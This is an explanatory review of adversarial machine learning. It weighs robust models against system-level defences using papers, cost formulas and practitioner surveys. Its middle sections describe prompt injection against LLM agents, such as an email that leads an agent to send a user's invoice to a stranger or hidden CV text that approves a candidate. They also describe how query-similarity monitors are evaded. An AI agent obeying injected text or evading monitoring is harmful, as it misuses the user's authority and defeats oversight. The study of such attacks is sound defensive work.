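A detector for malicious PDF files shows why security engineers distrust good test results. Its designers, Šrndić and Laskov, attacked it in 2013, and their most aggressive method got only 0.025% of malicious files past it. They thought the detector's complicated nonlinear calculation hid the important features from an attacker. According to Biggio and Roli, the method was in effect an attack on linear classifiers. An attack that followed the gradient also defeated nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such PDF detectors were vulnerable.

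Security engineers try to avoid this mistake by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A fixed random number added to every output would fail the second test, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

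A model's weights do badly on both tests, because replacing them means another training run and queries can reveal them. *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek's companion paper to the spam study, gave efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering a linear classifier that the attacker cannot inspect.

Testers can estimate a model's average error rate from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but that average cannot establish this kind of security. Carlini and colleagues call security a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no permitted attack works. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

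This also limits the performance view's best answer, which is to measure robust accuracy. Calculating robust accuracy exactly usually takes too much computation, so testers run a particular attack and count how often the model survives. This gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that such a score matters only to the extent that the attack would find the failures that exist. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the deterministic language-model defences it tested had close to 0% robustness against white-box attacks adapted to them, although these defences may still have practical value.

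### Attackers without the weights

Assuming full knowledge is a sensible way to test a defence, but most attackers will never see the weights of a commercial model. Biggio and Roli argue that this doesn't make the threat mostly theoretical, because no attacker starts from nothing. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

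This knowledge is often enough to build a substitute model. The attacker collects similar data, or sends inputs to the target and records its outputs, and trains the substitute on the result. They construct adversarial examples against the substitute, whose weights they know, and send those to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96% of their examples and Google's mislabeled 89%, although the substitute was only a logistic regression.

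Adversarial examples transfer more reliably between some models than others. In Papernot and colleagues' comparison of models for handwritten digits, a decision tree misclassified 47% to 89% of the adversarial examples, depending on the kind of model they came from, while a neural network misclassified 1% to 38%. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that transfer does not always occur and that researchers do not fully understand why it does.

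The difficulty of forcing one particular wrong label also protects few security products. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that when a detector has only two labels, such as "malicious" and "benign", an attacker has only one wrong label to aim for.

An attacker can also search on the target itself, without a substitute. Evans described a method that makes random changes to a malicious PDF file, sometimes using parts of harmless files. It opens each variant on an isolated machine to check that it still does damage, then builds on the variants that the detector scores as most benign. One simple insertion worked on 162 of 500 malicious files. A stricter detection threshold did not stop the search from finding variants that evaded the detector. Hiding the detector's score would not have stopped it either, since a later version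 needed only the yes-or-no verdict.

Query attacks can require many queries, but here too an average can be misleading. Evans reported that one black-box attack on CIFAR-10 photographs took an average of 60,378 queries per image, but only 15,795 for the 20 easiest images. An attacker who needs failures on any 20 images will want the easy ones, and a simple rule for picking promising images came within 30% of the query count for a perfect choice. A defender who reported the overall average would have overstated the protection several times over.

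These experiments used models that are small by today's standards, and the 2016 services are long out of date. The experiments still show that an attacker doesn't need inside access, because the methods require only sending inputs and seeing the outputs.

### When a wrong answer becomes an action

A fooled classifier returns a wrong label, and any harm depends on what somebody does with the label. Developers now often use language models as agents, connecting them to tools such as email, files and web browsers and letting them decide which to use. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes the result as a shift from incorrect text to incorrect actions.

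Suppose that a user asks an agent to summarise an email, as in the earlier example, and the email contains a sentence telling the agent to send the latest invoice to a stranger. The sender has no access to the mailbox, but the agent has the user's permission to read and send email. If the agent treats the sentence as an instruction, it sends the invoice, and the mail server accepts the request because it comes from an authorised account. *AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on defences, assumes that such an attacker can only write text for the agent to read, and cannot alter the agent, its standing instructions or its tools.

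Since the 1980s, security engineers have called a version of this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to misuse its authority. This helps explain why agents strengthen the security view. An attacker who manipulates an agent can do whatever the agent can do, so a single mistake can matter far more than its share of the error rate suggests. For example, a misread sentence that is harmless in an agent that can only write summaries is serious in one that can make payments.

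The mistake can also spread. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injected instruction can affect which tool an agent picks, what information it passes to the tool, and how it interprets results from earlier steps. The attacker also needs less skill than before. *Silent Egress* (2026) compares the attack with server-side request forgery, a conventional attack that makes a server send requests for the attacker. That attack requires knowing how to format the request, but someone attacking an agent can describe what they want in ordinary language and leave the agent to work out the details.

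Retries become easier too, because the attacker can spread them over many victims. If agents independently obeyed an injected instruction 1% of the time, an attacker who emailed it to 300 users could expect about three successes, each with a different person's privileges. Agents built on the same model will tend to respond alike, so the actual number of successes could be zero or much higher than three.

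Language models lack a protection that older software has. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the commands and the data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), explains that a language model has no such built-in separation, and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". In one of the agency's examples, reported by the news site The Record, hidden text in a CV tells a recruitment system to approve the candidate for interview. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give it less authority, but the model receives both the CV and the developers' instructions as text, and may still follow the hidden instruction.

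### Attackers, policies and patches

Critics of the security view fairly object that many published attacks have no plausible attacker. Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection to work on invisible changes and altered stop signs, and their opponents concede much of it. Carlini and colleagues admit that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, and that limits on the size of a change match real threats poorly. They defend tests with such limits, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

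That justifies the test but does not identify a likely attacker, which requires looking at who would profit. Participants in a workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on in 2023 expected attacks mainly where criminals could make money or states could gain an advantage, and knew of some evidence that hackers had already exploited deep learning systems. Gilmer and colleagues themselves list spam, malware and pirated broadcasts as cases with motivated attackers. Other cases can be roughly sorted using Lowd and Meek's approach, by comparing the cost of finding a failure with what the attacker can earn by reusing it. Many attacks demonstrated in laboratories will not earn back their cost, but an attack on an agent with access to thousands of mailboxes easily could.

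Another objection is that CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability requires a security policy that someone can violate, and few developers write down what an image classifier must never do. Carlini and colleagues would answer that anyone who claims a model is robust has to state a threat model anyway, since otherwise no experiment could disprove the claim. The policy for a spam filter or a malware detector is obvious even if unwritten. Where no policy exists, as perhaps with the holiday photographs, defenders of the security view can call the mistakes ordinary errors without weakening their case much.

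The policy is easier to state for agents, because most users would agree that a stranger's email should not control their account. *AgentVisor* counts an attack as successful when the agent makes a tool call outside both its standing instructions and its user's intentions. But a user's intentions can be vague. Someone who tells an agent to "deal with my inbox" wants it to act on some of the requests there. *Silent Egress* traces the confusion to this vagueness, since the agent can identify whom it works for but cannot reliably tell what that person meant. In such cases the objection still has some force, and the developer has to settle the policy before anyone can say whether an action violated it.

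The last objection is practical, since a flaw that nobody can patch seems out of place in a process built around patches. The flaws also change while people are tracking them. Musser and colleagues note that a weakness may not last long in a model whose owner keeps retraining it, and that an attack or a fix for one fine-tuned version may not work on the next. Several workshop participants thought that AI vulnerabilities were, in some important respects, more like algorithmic bias than software flaws, which is closer to the performance view.

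Even so, the participants thought existing procedures were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities and saw no need for a separate set. The NCSC likewise wants organisations to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the agency thinks the problem may never be fully preventable. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes its advice that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

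## The case for protecting the system instead of the model

People who hold the system view would extend the NCSC's advice on prompt injection to adversarial examples in general. They doubt that changing the model is usually the best way to stop an attacker.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) make this case at length in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They distinguish security from robustness. Security, as they use the word, includes everything a company does to maintain, check and deploy a model reliably. Robustness comes from measures that make the model itself hard to fool. The main drawbacks of these measures are extra training and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. A company can therefore run a secure product even if its model is easy to fool. Raff and colleagues think that starting with robustness is likely to be counterproductive for most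 companies.

### The model as one layer among several

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives Facebook's spam defences as an example of such a product. A spammer had to get past four layers. The first looked for signs of automation, such as scripts that send many requests in a short time. The second checked whether the account was fake or stolen. The third looked for unusual behaviour, for example in how fast the account acted. Only the fourth judged the content itself, using the kind of deep network that research papers typically attack.

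A blocked spammer usually could not tell which layer had caught them. Facebook might ban the account, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, or wait and see, and it could respond differently to the same post at different times.

This uncertainty can matter a great deal. Suppose that each of four layers independently stops nine attempts out of ten. A spammer who changes everything at random each time gets through once in 10,000 attempts. If the spammer can see which layer blocked the post, and can fix that part without disturbing the rest, each layer takes about ten attempts, or about 40 in total. (The figures are invented, and real layers are not independent.)

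The protection therefore depends partly on secrecy, contrary to Kerckhoffs's rule. Apruzzese and colleagues answer that attackers with limited knowledge are a likely threat in practice, so defences against them are also worth studying.

They also looked for adversarial examples in actual use. In July 2022 a security company's phishing detector, which compares logos and other visual features of web pages, marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The phishers had restyled the company name on 25 of the pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company name on 16. None of these changes requires access to a model's weights or calculation of its gradient.

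Somebody still altered these pages to fool a model, so the finding concerns how attackers work, not whether they exist. It is also limited because the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. Biggio and Roli expect a capable attacker to make a model confidently wrong, and the sample would have excluded such pages. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out gradient methods even for the pages they examined.

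Simple methods can also defeat several detectors at once. In a 2021 competition, contestants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages without changing their appearance. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 608 queries was one person, who finished on day 12. The winning pair finished on day 42, after following the other teams' results to keep their own count down. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the work involved. The contestants also saw a score after each query, which phishers normally don't.

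Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to estimate costs for both attackers and defenders. An attacker will usually take the cheapest route that works, and a defender has reason to spend money first on stopping attacks that are both likely and harmful. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems, and 27% did not mention economics.

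### Access that would already be a security failure

Many published attacks assume that the attacker has detailed knowledge of the model or can query it without limit. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) asks how the attacker would get that access, and whether getting it would point to a larger security failure unrelated to machine learning.

Their main example is an attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The supposed attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to read a patient's file and makes other requests to disguise the important one. The attack assumes that this person knows exactly how the detector works. Eykholt and colleagues reply that medical staff would need help from someone in the IT department, and that with that help they could bypass the detector entirely.

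The attacker would also need to know which other requests the hospital's staff had made. Each week's log averaged about 82,500 requests, and even the weaker version of the attack assumed that the attacker knew 30% of them, or about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 in a week. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts one request per patient and leaves out what the doctor learns from colleagues, but the gap is very large.

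An outsider has to probe the model instead, and probing leaves traces. Eykholt and colleagues attacked an image classifier for CIFAR-10 while a monitor compared each new query with the previous 50. The monitor raised an alarm if two queries were suspiciously similar, as they tend to be when an attacker adjusts an image step by step. The attacker won by fooling the classifier before the alarm went off:

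| Attack | Wins in 100 trials, ordinary model | Wins in 100 trials, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Either attack, no monitor | 100 | 100 |
| White-box, with monitor | 41 | 7 |
| Black-box, with monitor | 24 | 13 |

Monitoring stopped most attacks without any change to the model. But it worked better on the adversarially trained model, because an attacker needed more queries to fool that model and so was more likely to be caught. Based on these figures, a company that can afford both defences has a reason to use both.

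A patient attacker can get around the monitor. When Eykholt and colleagues put enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones, the attack succeeded almost every time. An attacker can also use harmless queries to build a substitute model and do the rest of the work offline. Eykholt and colleagues concede both points but argue that even a delay gives operators time to respond.

The argument about access is much stronger for white-box attacks than for black-box ones. If a stranger has a copy of a hospital's detector, that suggests a breach, but a black-box attacker can query a translation service as an ordinary customer. In three of the four recorded cases that Eykholt and colleagues examined, the operator had deliberately made the model available for queries.

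### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues compare the cost of errors with and without a robust model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy the company gives up by making the model robust. An error under attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If one ordinary error costs 1 unit, the expected cost per input is

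(1 − p)(1 − A) + rp.

The robust model has an error rate of 1 − A + z. The equation applies this rate to attacks as well as to ordinary inputs, which gives

(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + rp(1 − A + z).

The robust model is cheaper if the second amount is smaller than the first. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − A) from both leaves the condition

(1 − p)z + rp(1 − A + z) < rp,

and collecting the terms in z gives

z < rpA / (1 − p + rp).

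Raff and colleagues work out the case in which the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same. The limit is then 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Other values of p and r change the result enormously. The table shows the largest accuracy loss, in percentage points, at which a robust model still breaks even:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack errors cost the same | Cost 10 times as much | Cost 100 times as much |
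|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

In published experiments, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by roughly 4 to 10 points. If 1% of inputs are attacks, that loss is far too large when all errors are equally harmful. It may or may not be acceptable when errors on attacks are ten times as harmful as other errors, and it is easily acceptable when they are 100 times as harmful.

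Raff and colleagues call equal costs unrealistic. If a bank's model approves a bad loan by mistake, the borrower may repay it, or a court may order them to. A fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that will not cooperate, and the loss could be orders of magnitude larger. So the advice that most companies should do without robust models depends on both their formula and their judgement that attacks on most companies are rare.

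Few companies are likely to know p or r. Raff and colleagues suggest having people check a random sample of predictions, which would put an upper limit on p. If 300 sampled inputs include no attacks, p is probably below 1%. But if errors on attacks cost 100 times as much as other errors, an attack rate of even 0.1% would justify giving up 8.6 points of accuracy. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 checks. The people checking must also be able to recognise an attack, and the result applies only to the period they sampled.

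### Adding training costs and imperfect robustness

The equations that follow in the paper need correcting. In the second, one term lacks a factor of z, and the one that adds training costs has a minus sign where there should be a plus. With the sign corrected, and equal costs for all errors, a robust model pays only if the cost of an error is greater than

D / (Ap − z),

where D is the extra cost of robust training. This is the result that Raff and colleagues state. Since the other terms are costs per prediction, D has to be one as well. If z is larger than Ap, a robust model doesn't pay at any price.

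Suppose that robust training costs an extra $1 million and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, with A at 95% and p at 1% as before. Over 10 million predictions, D is 10 cents, and robust training is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $22. Over a billion predictions, that threshold falls to about 22 cents. Training costs therefore matter little for high-volume services but may be decisive for a small company.

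Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. That looks high for plain adversarial training. Running a ten-step attack on every training image adds ten passes through the network, so training takes about eleven times the ordinary computation, although a robust model may also need to be larger.

They also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their first equation implies the opposite, because the acceptable loss z increases with A.

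Raff and colleagues' formula also understates the case against building robust models, because it assumes that they are as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs. Real ones are much less accurate under attack. In the tests by Eykholt and colleagues, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.07% to 82.60% and raised accuracy under a white-box attack from 2.25% to 51.59%. If 1% of inputs were attacks of this kind, adversarial training would reduce total harm only if an error under attack did at least 21 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues' formula would put this figure at about 13. For the black-box attack, which was less successful against the ordinary model, the figure rises to 27.

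### Which attacks are realistic

Raff and colleagues then rate three types of attack at three levels of access. The types are poisoning, evasion and inversion. In an inversion attack, the attacker extracts the training data or copies the model. Gray-box access lies between black-box and white-box: the attacker knows some details of the system.

| Type of attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
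|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

Raff and colleagues call an attack unrealistic if it is unlikely to happen unless the company has been negligent, and impractical if the information it requires would cost the attacker too much. A solvable attack is a real threat that tools other than a robust model can handle. For example, a company can add carefully measured randomness to a model's outputs so that they reveal little about any one person's data. An attack is realistic if an attacker can reasonably expect it to succeed. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model an important defence against these attacks.

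The ratings are their own judgements about an average company, and they warn that a specific company may face different risks. They rate white-box attacks as impractical mainly because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. For example, someone who can secretly change a hospital's scans to fool a diagnostic model could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record.

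Evasion, the type of attack that uses adversarial examples, is the only type they rate as realistic. Their case for avoiding robust models therefore depends on keeping evasion rare by other means, such as limiting who can use a model and for what. They also cite experiments in which gray-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

An average success rate of 33% is still a concern because attackers can retry, and Papernot and colleagues succeeded far more often against Amazon's and Google's classifiers. Success rates vary so much between targets that the average is a poor guide to the risk for a particular product.

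### What happens when attackers respond

In the cost model, p is fixed, but attackers decide how often to attack. If a fraudster finds an input that works and p rises from 1% to 10%, the acceptable accuracy loss at r = 10 rises from 8.7 to 50 points. A company that saved money by keeping its ordinary model could lose that saving before it could train another model.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, analysed this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both want to maximise their returns, and the attacker can influence only a limited share of the inputs. Attacking pays if the success rate is higher than

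(cost of an attempt + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure).

If an attempt costs one cent, success brings in $10 and failure has no penalty, attacking is profitable when more than 0.1% of attempts succeed. Samsinger and colleagues conclude that when attempts are cheap and mostly go unpunished, a rational attacker with any realistic chance of success will always attack.

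A partly robust model does not make the attack unprofitable by itself. The white-box attack on Eykholt and colleagues' adversarially trained model succeeded 48% of the time, far above the 0.1% the attacker needs. If each failure costs the attacker $10, perhaps because the operator closes an account that was expensive to create, the required success rate rises to just over 50%. Attacking the robust model is then unprofitable, but attacking the ordinary model, which the same attack fooled 98% of the time, still pays. In this example, deterring the attacker requires both the penalty and the robust model.

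Even if attackers always attack, the defender may do better with the ordinary model, because attackers control only some of the inputs. For one well-known pair of CIFAR-10 models, Samsinger and colleagues found that the ordinary model gave more correct answers when attacks made up less than about 17% of inputs. They think attackers may in practice be able to influence as few as 1% of inputs.

This supports Raff and colleagues, but only where errors caused by attacks do about as much harm as other errors, as Samsinger and colleagues assume. The limit on the attacker's share can also change, because an attacker can open more accounts and send more inputs on a service that anyone can join. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), which covers computer security in general, reports that a defender's best level of spending is usually well above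 the level calculated without accounting for how attackers respond.

If a company improves only its conventional security and the accuracy of its models, Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks eventually to become the easiest way into its systems. They therefore want robustness to be at least part of companies' long-term plans, a more cautious position than their title suggests.

### When the outer controls are not enough

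The outer layers can also fail, and they may fail on the same attacks. If four layers each stop 90% of attacks but all miss the same ones, 10% get through, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if the layers failed independently. For example, an attacker who pays real people to post spam from their own accounts may get past the checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual behaviour, leaving only the content classifier to stop the post. Controls can also inconvenience users and create work for staff, as Raff and colleagues point out.

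Some companies give attackers the model as part of the product. Anyone can buy antivirus software, take it apart and test files against it at home, where the vendor can't see the queries. Raff and colleagues discuss one such product and conclude that robust machine learning was among the few workable defences. A company that builds on an open-weight model may have a similar problem, because attackers can study the original even if the company keeps its own version private.

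They also make an exception for companies that have already lost their model or training data to thieves. Robustness then becomes a second line of defence after conventional security has failed. More generally, they recommend work on robustness, along with risk assessments and changes to the surrounding process, for three groups:

- organisations that offer attackers a large reward, such as banks
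- companies whose models become part of other companies' products
- governments and their suppliers, who may face attacks by other states

These exceptions cover many of the cases that concern people who hold the security view. The remaining disagreement is mostly about ordinary companies, where the argument for the system view is stronger because attackers have less to gain.

The argument applies less well to agents based on language models. Eykholt and colleagues describe prompt injection and jailbreaks as the new form of evasion, and note that people have bypassed various filters placed before and after the model. Their point about suspicious access helps little here, since an attacker may need only the victim's email address. The company can still reduce r by limiting what the agent may do. If a cap on payments reduces the cost of an attack from 100 times that of an ordinary error to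 10 times, then at 1% attacks the acceptable accuracy loss falls from 47.7 to 8.7 points, and a robust model becomes much harder to justify. But a user who wants an agent to pay bills has to let it make some payments, and within the cap their money still depends on whether the model can distinguish a real bill from an attacker's.

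## What surveys and interviews of practitioners found

People who favour protecting the system assume that most companies face few attacks and can judge their own risk. Researchers have tried to check such assumptions by asking the people who build and protect AI systems. Six studies published between 2020 and 2026 cover attacks on machine learning. None of the results below comes from asking practitioners directly whether adversarial examples are a performance problem or a security problem, so the evidence on that comes from related questions.

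### Relevant, but not a security issue

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) gave 139 practitioners an anonymous questionnaire. About two-thirds were machine learning engineers, researchers or data scientists. The researchers described evasion, without naming it, as altering test data "to harm model performance during deployment", and asked participants whether this threat was relevant to their work, and why.

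Fifty-four people explained why they considered evasion relevant. Two of the researchers sorted the replies independently and counted only the labels they agreed on. Eleven replies mentioned the effect on the model's performance. Six said that evasion mattered but was not a security issue, and one of these suggested that "it may be a case of overfitting". Four said evasion was easy to carry out, and four said it was hard to defend against.

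The six hold something like the performance view. They make up one in nine of those who explained why evasion was relevant, but that is a poor estimate of how common the view is, because nobody asked the other 48 to choose between performance and security. The 11 replies about performance are even weaker evidence, because the question had already described evasion as harming performance, and a security engineer might worry about it for that reason.

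Another 49 people explained why evasion was not relevant to them. Eleven said that an attacker could not get at the data, ten pointed to the particular use of their model, and seven doubted that anyone would bother. One worked with podcasts and explained that several distributors stored the audio, so an attacker would have to corrupt it in more than one place. (Five replies missed the point and discussed the quality of the training data.)

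Many practitioners who dismissed evasion had treated it as a security question. They had considered access and motive, which are parts of a threat model, and decided that they had no attacker. Some who took evasion seriously thought of it as an ordinary failure. A survey that measures only concern therefore can't show whether people see evasion as a security problem or a performance problem.

Grosse and colleagues call a failure a safety issue if it is benign and a security issue if an attacker causes it, and they conclude that participants conflated the two. They point to similar findings outside machine learning, including a 1992 study in which managers ranked deliberate threats below accidental ones. But "conflated" may be unfair to the six. Their replies are too short to show whether someone who says that evasion is overfitting has confused an attack with an accident or has decided that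 the remedy is the same either way.

### What practitioners worry about

The earliest of the six studies comes from Microsoft. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. They described 22 as working in security-sensitive fields, such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person.

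All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but put most of their effort into conventional security. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

The interviewers also asked each organisation to pick the one attack that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered road signs. (The published answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

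Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. They note that the organisations did not make things like cars or drones, which may explain the lack of interest in physical attacks. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so the ranking partly reflects what people had heard of. Because each organisation could pick only one attack, it could consider adversarial examples serious and still choose another.

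A larger problem with using this result to settle the classification is that Kumar and colleagues deliberately limited the interviews to failures caused by a malicious attacker. They left out blurred or corrupted inputs and naturally occurring adversarial examples, so participants had no occasion to say that these and the attacks were the same problem.

The survey of 139 practitioners began with a more open question. Before mentioning any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked for the most pressing security challenges in the participant's work with AI. One reply could receive several labels:

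| Subject of the concern | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Data, such as leaks and the risks of sharing it | 52 |
| Conventional security, such as access control | 35 |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 |
| Security within the organisation, such as convincing managers of a risk | 20 |
| Privacy | 16 |
| Ordinary machine learning problems | 10 |

Respondents mentioned conventional security more often than attacks on machine learning, which agrees with the Microsoft interviews. Only three replies mentioned evasion. The 52 labels for data are hard to interpret because an answer like "data security" could refer to a stolen database or a poisoned training set.

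The last row shows the reverse: some people who were asked about security named a performance problem. They named concept drift, in which a model gets worse without any attacker because the world has changed since its training.

When the questionnaire later described particular attacks, participants gave evasion the second-highest average rating, behind poisoning. However, the questionnaire always described poisoning first, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that participants grew tired and rated the later attacks lower. The questionnaire also included an invented attack, a pattern in the training data that would delete the model after training. Some participants reported high concern about it, but the average rating was far below those of the real attacks, so participants were not simply marking everything as dangerous.

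### What they say has happened

Far fewer people reported an attack than worried about one. In the same survey, 24 of the 139 participants said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, and Grosse and colleagues asked them to describe the most severe case:

| Type of case described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack | 4 |
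| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Of the three evasion cases that the 139 participants reported, only one was a fairly clear attack, in which users spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two were image recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

The true number is probably higher, because 17 of the 24 had seen more than one circumvention and the form had room only for the worst. In answer to a different question, a participant described users who tested comments to see what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters and then shared the results. This is evasion much like Lowd and Meek's good-word attack. Other attacks may have gone unnoticed.

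Some cases were hard to classify even when the details were known. One participant described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a single family of malware had become so common in the data that a new model performed worse than the old one. The participant blamed a badly configured filter. Criminals had written the malware, but apparently nobody had aimed it at the model. In one of the poisoning cases, workers labelling training data feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the work. They acted deliberately, but the case was as much a labour dispute as a technical attack.

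Participants who had seen a circumvention were not significantly more worried about any particular attack, but there were only 24 of them, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Those who expected an attack in the next 12 months rated evasion and poisoning as more relevant. Only 17% of participants considered the risk of such an attack high or very high, and about half considered it low or very low.

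Access to AI systems is easier to measure than attacks on them. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 and asked what an outsider could see or change in their AI systems. An outsider had enough access for a white-box evasion attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%.

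They also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that 11 published black-box attacks required:

| Queries available to an outsider | Share of participants | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
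| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few companies set their query limit at the number of queries most published attacks need. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent. About 24% of participants, the total for the last three kinds of access, have systems that would allow such an attack.

These figures support the system view's claim that white-box attacks are usually unrealistic, but they are also a reason not to extend that claim to black-box attacks. They measure only the opportunity to attack, and an open system may have nothing worth attacking. They also count only the general public's access. Employees and clients may have more, so total exposure could be larger.

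### Where the boundary blurs

Questionnaires allow little room for explanation, and interviews give a better idea of how people reason. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, held 15 interviews at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Participants drew their machine learning process on a digital whiteboard and added the threats they saw. Two multinational companies declined to take part after assessing the risk. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says that the COVID-19 pandemic moved them online, so the year is probably a mistake.)

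Many participants, when asked about attacks on the model, described attacks on the systems around it. One, asked about evasion, said that an attacker would need to know how the company deployed the model and "which keys we use". An attacker who can send inputs to a model doesn't need keys to fool it. Another participant took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software library, whereas in machine learning it means a hidden trigger that a model learns during training.

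The participants accepted stolen passwords and compromised servers as real threats, but seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack a model. Four placed the responsibility on others, such as clients or other teams. One participant who worked in cybersecurity had seen ordinary criminals commit partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems or the processes around them, but thought these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. This fits the crude alterations that Apruzzese and colleagues found on phishing pages.

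The interviews also show why classifying adversarial examples as a performance or a security problem can seem unimportant in daily work. Eight participants mentioned measures that make attacks on a model harder, but they had often introduced these for other reasons. Two retrained their models to improve them, and another two saw retraining as a protection. Some had people check the model's output to improve it, without attackers in mind.

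A team's purpose can still change how it carries out the same measure. One participant's company sent inputs back for retraining when the model was uncertain about them. This is sensible for reducing ordinary errors, but it would miss attacks that make the model confidently wrong, which Biggio and Roli expect from a capable attacker. A team that retrained for protection would also have to check the model's confident answers for mistakes.

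Companies' stated goals lean towards performance. Of the 14 participants who completed the background form, 13 said performance was on their company's checklist for AI, and six said security was. Bieringer and colleagues had a category for people who saw attacks on machine learning as "a feature, not a bug or security issue", but they don't report how many fell into it. Most participants described the model as one step in a larger process, which is consistent with the system view.

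### Why so few teams test for attacks

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers and found little sign that companies leave their models undefended because they have considered the risk and accepted it. They recruited participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

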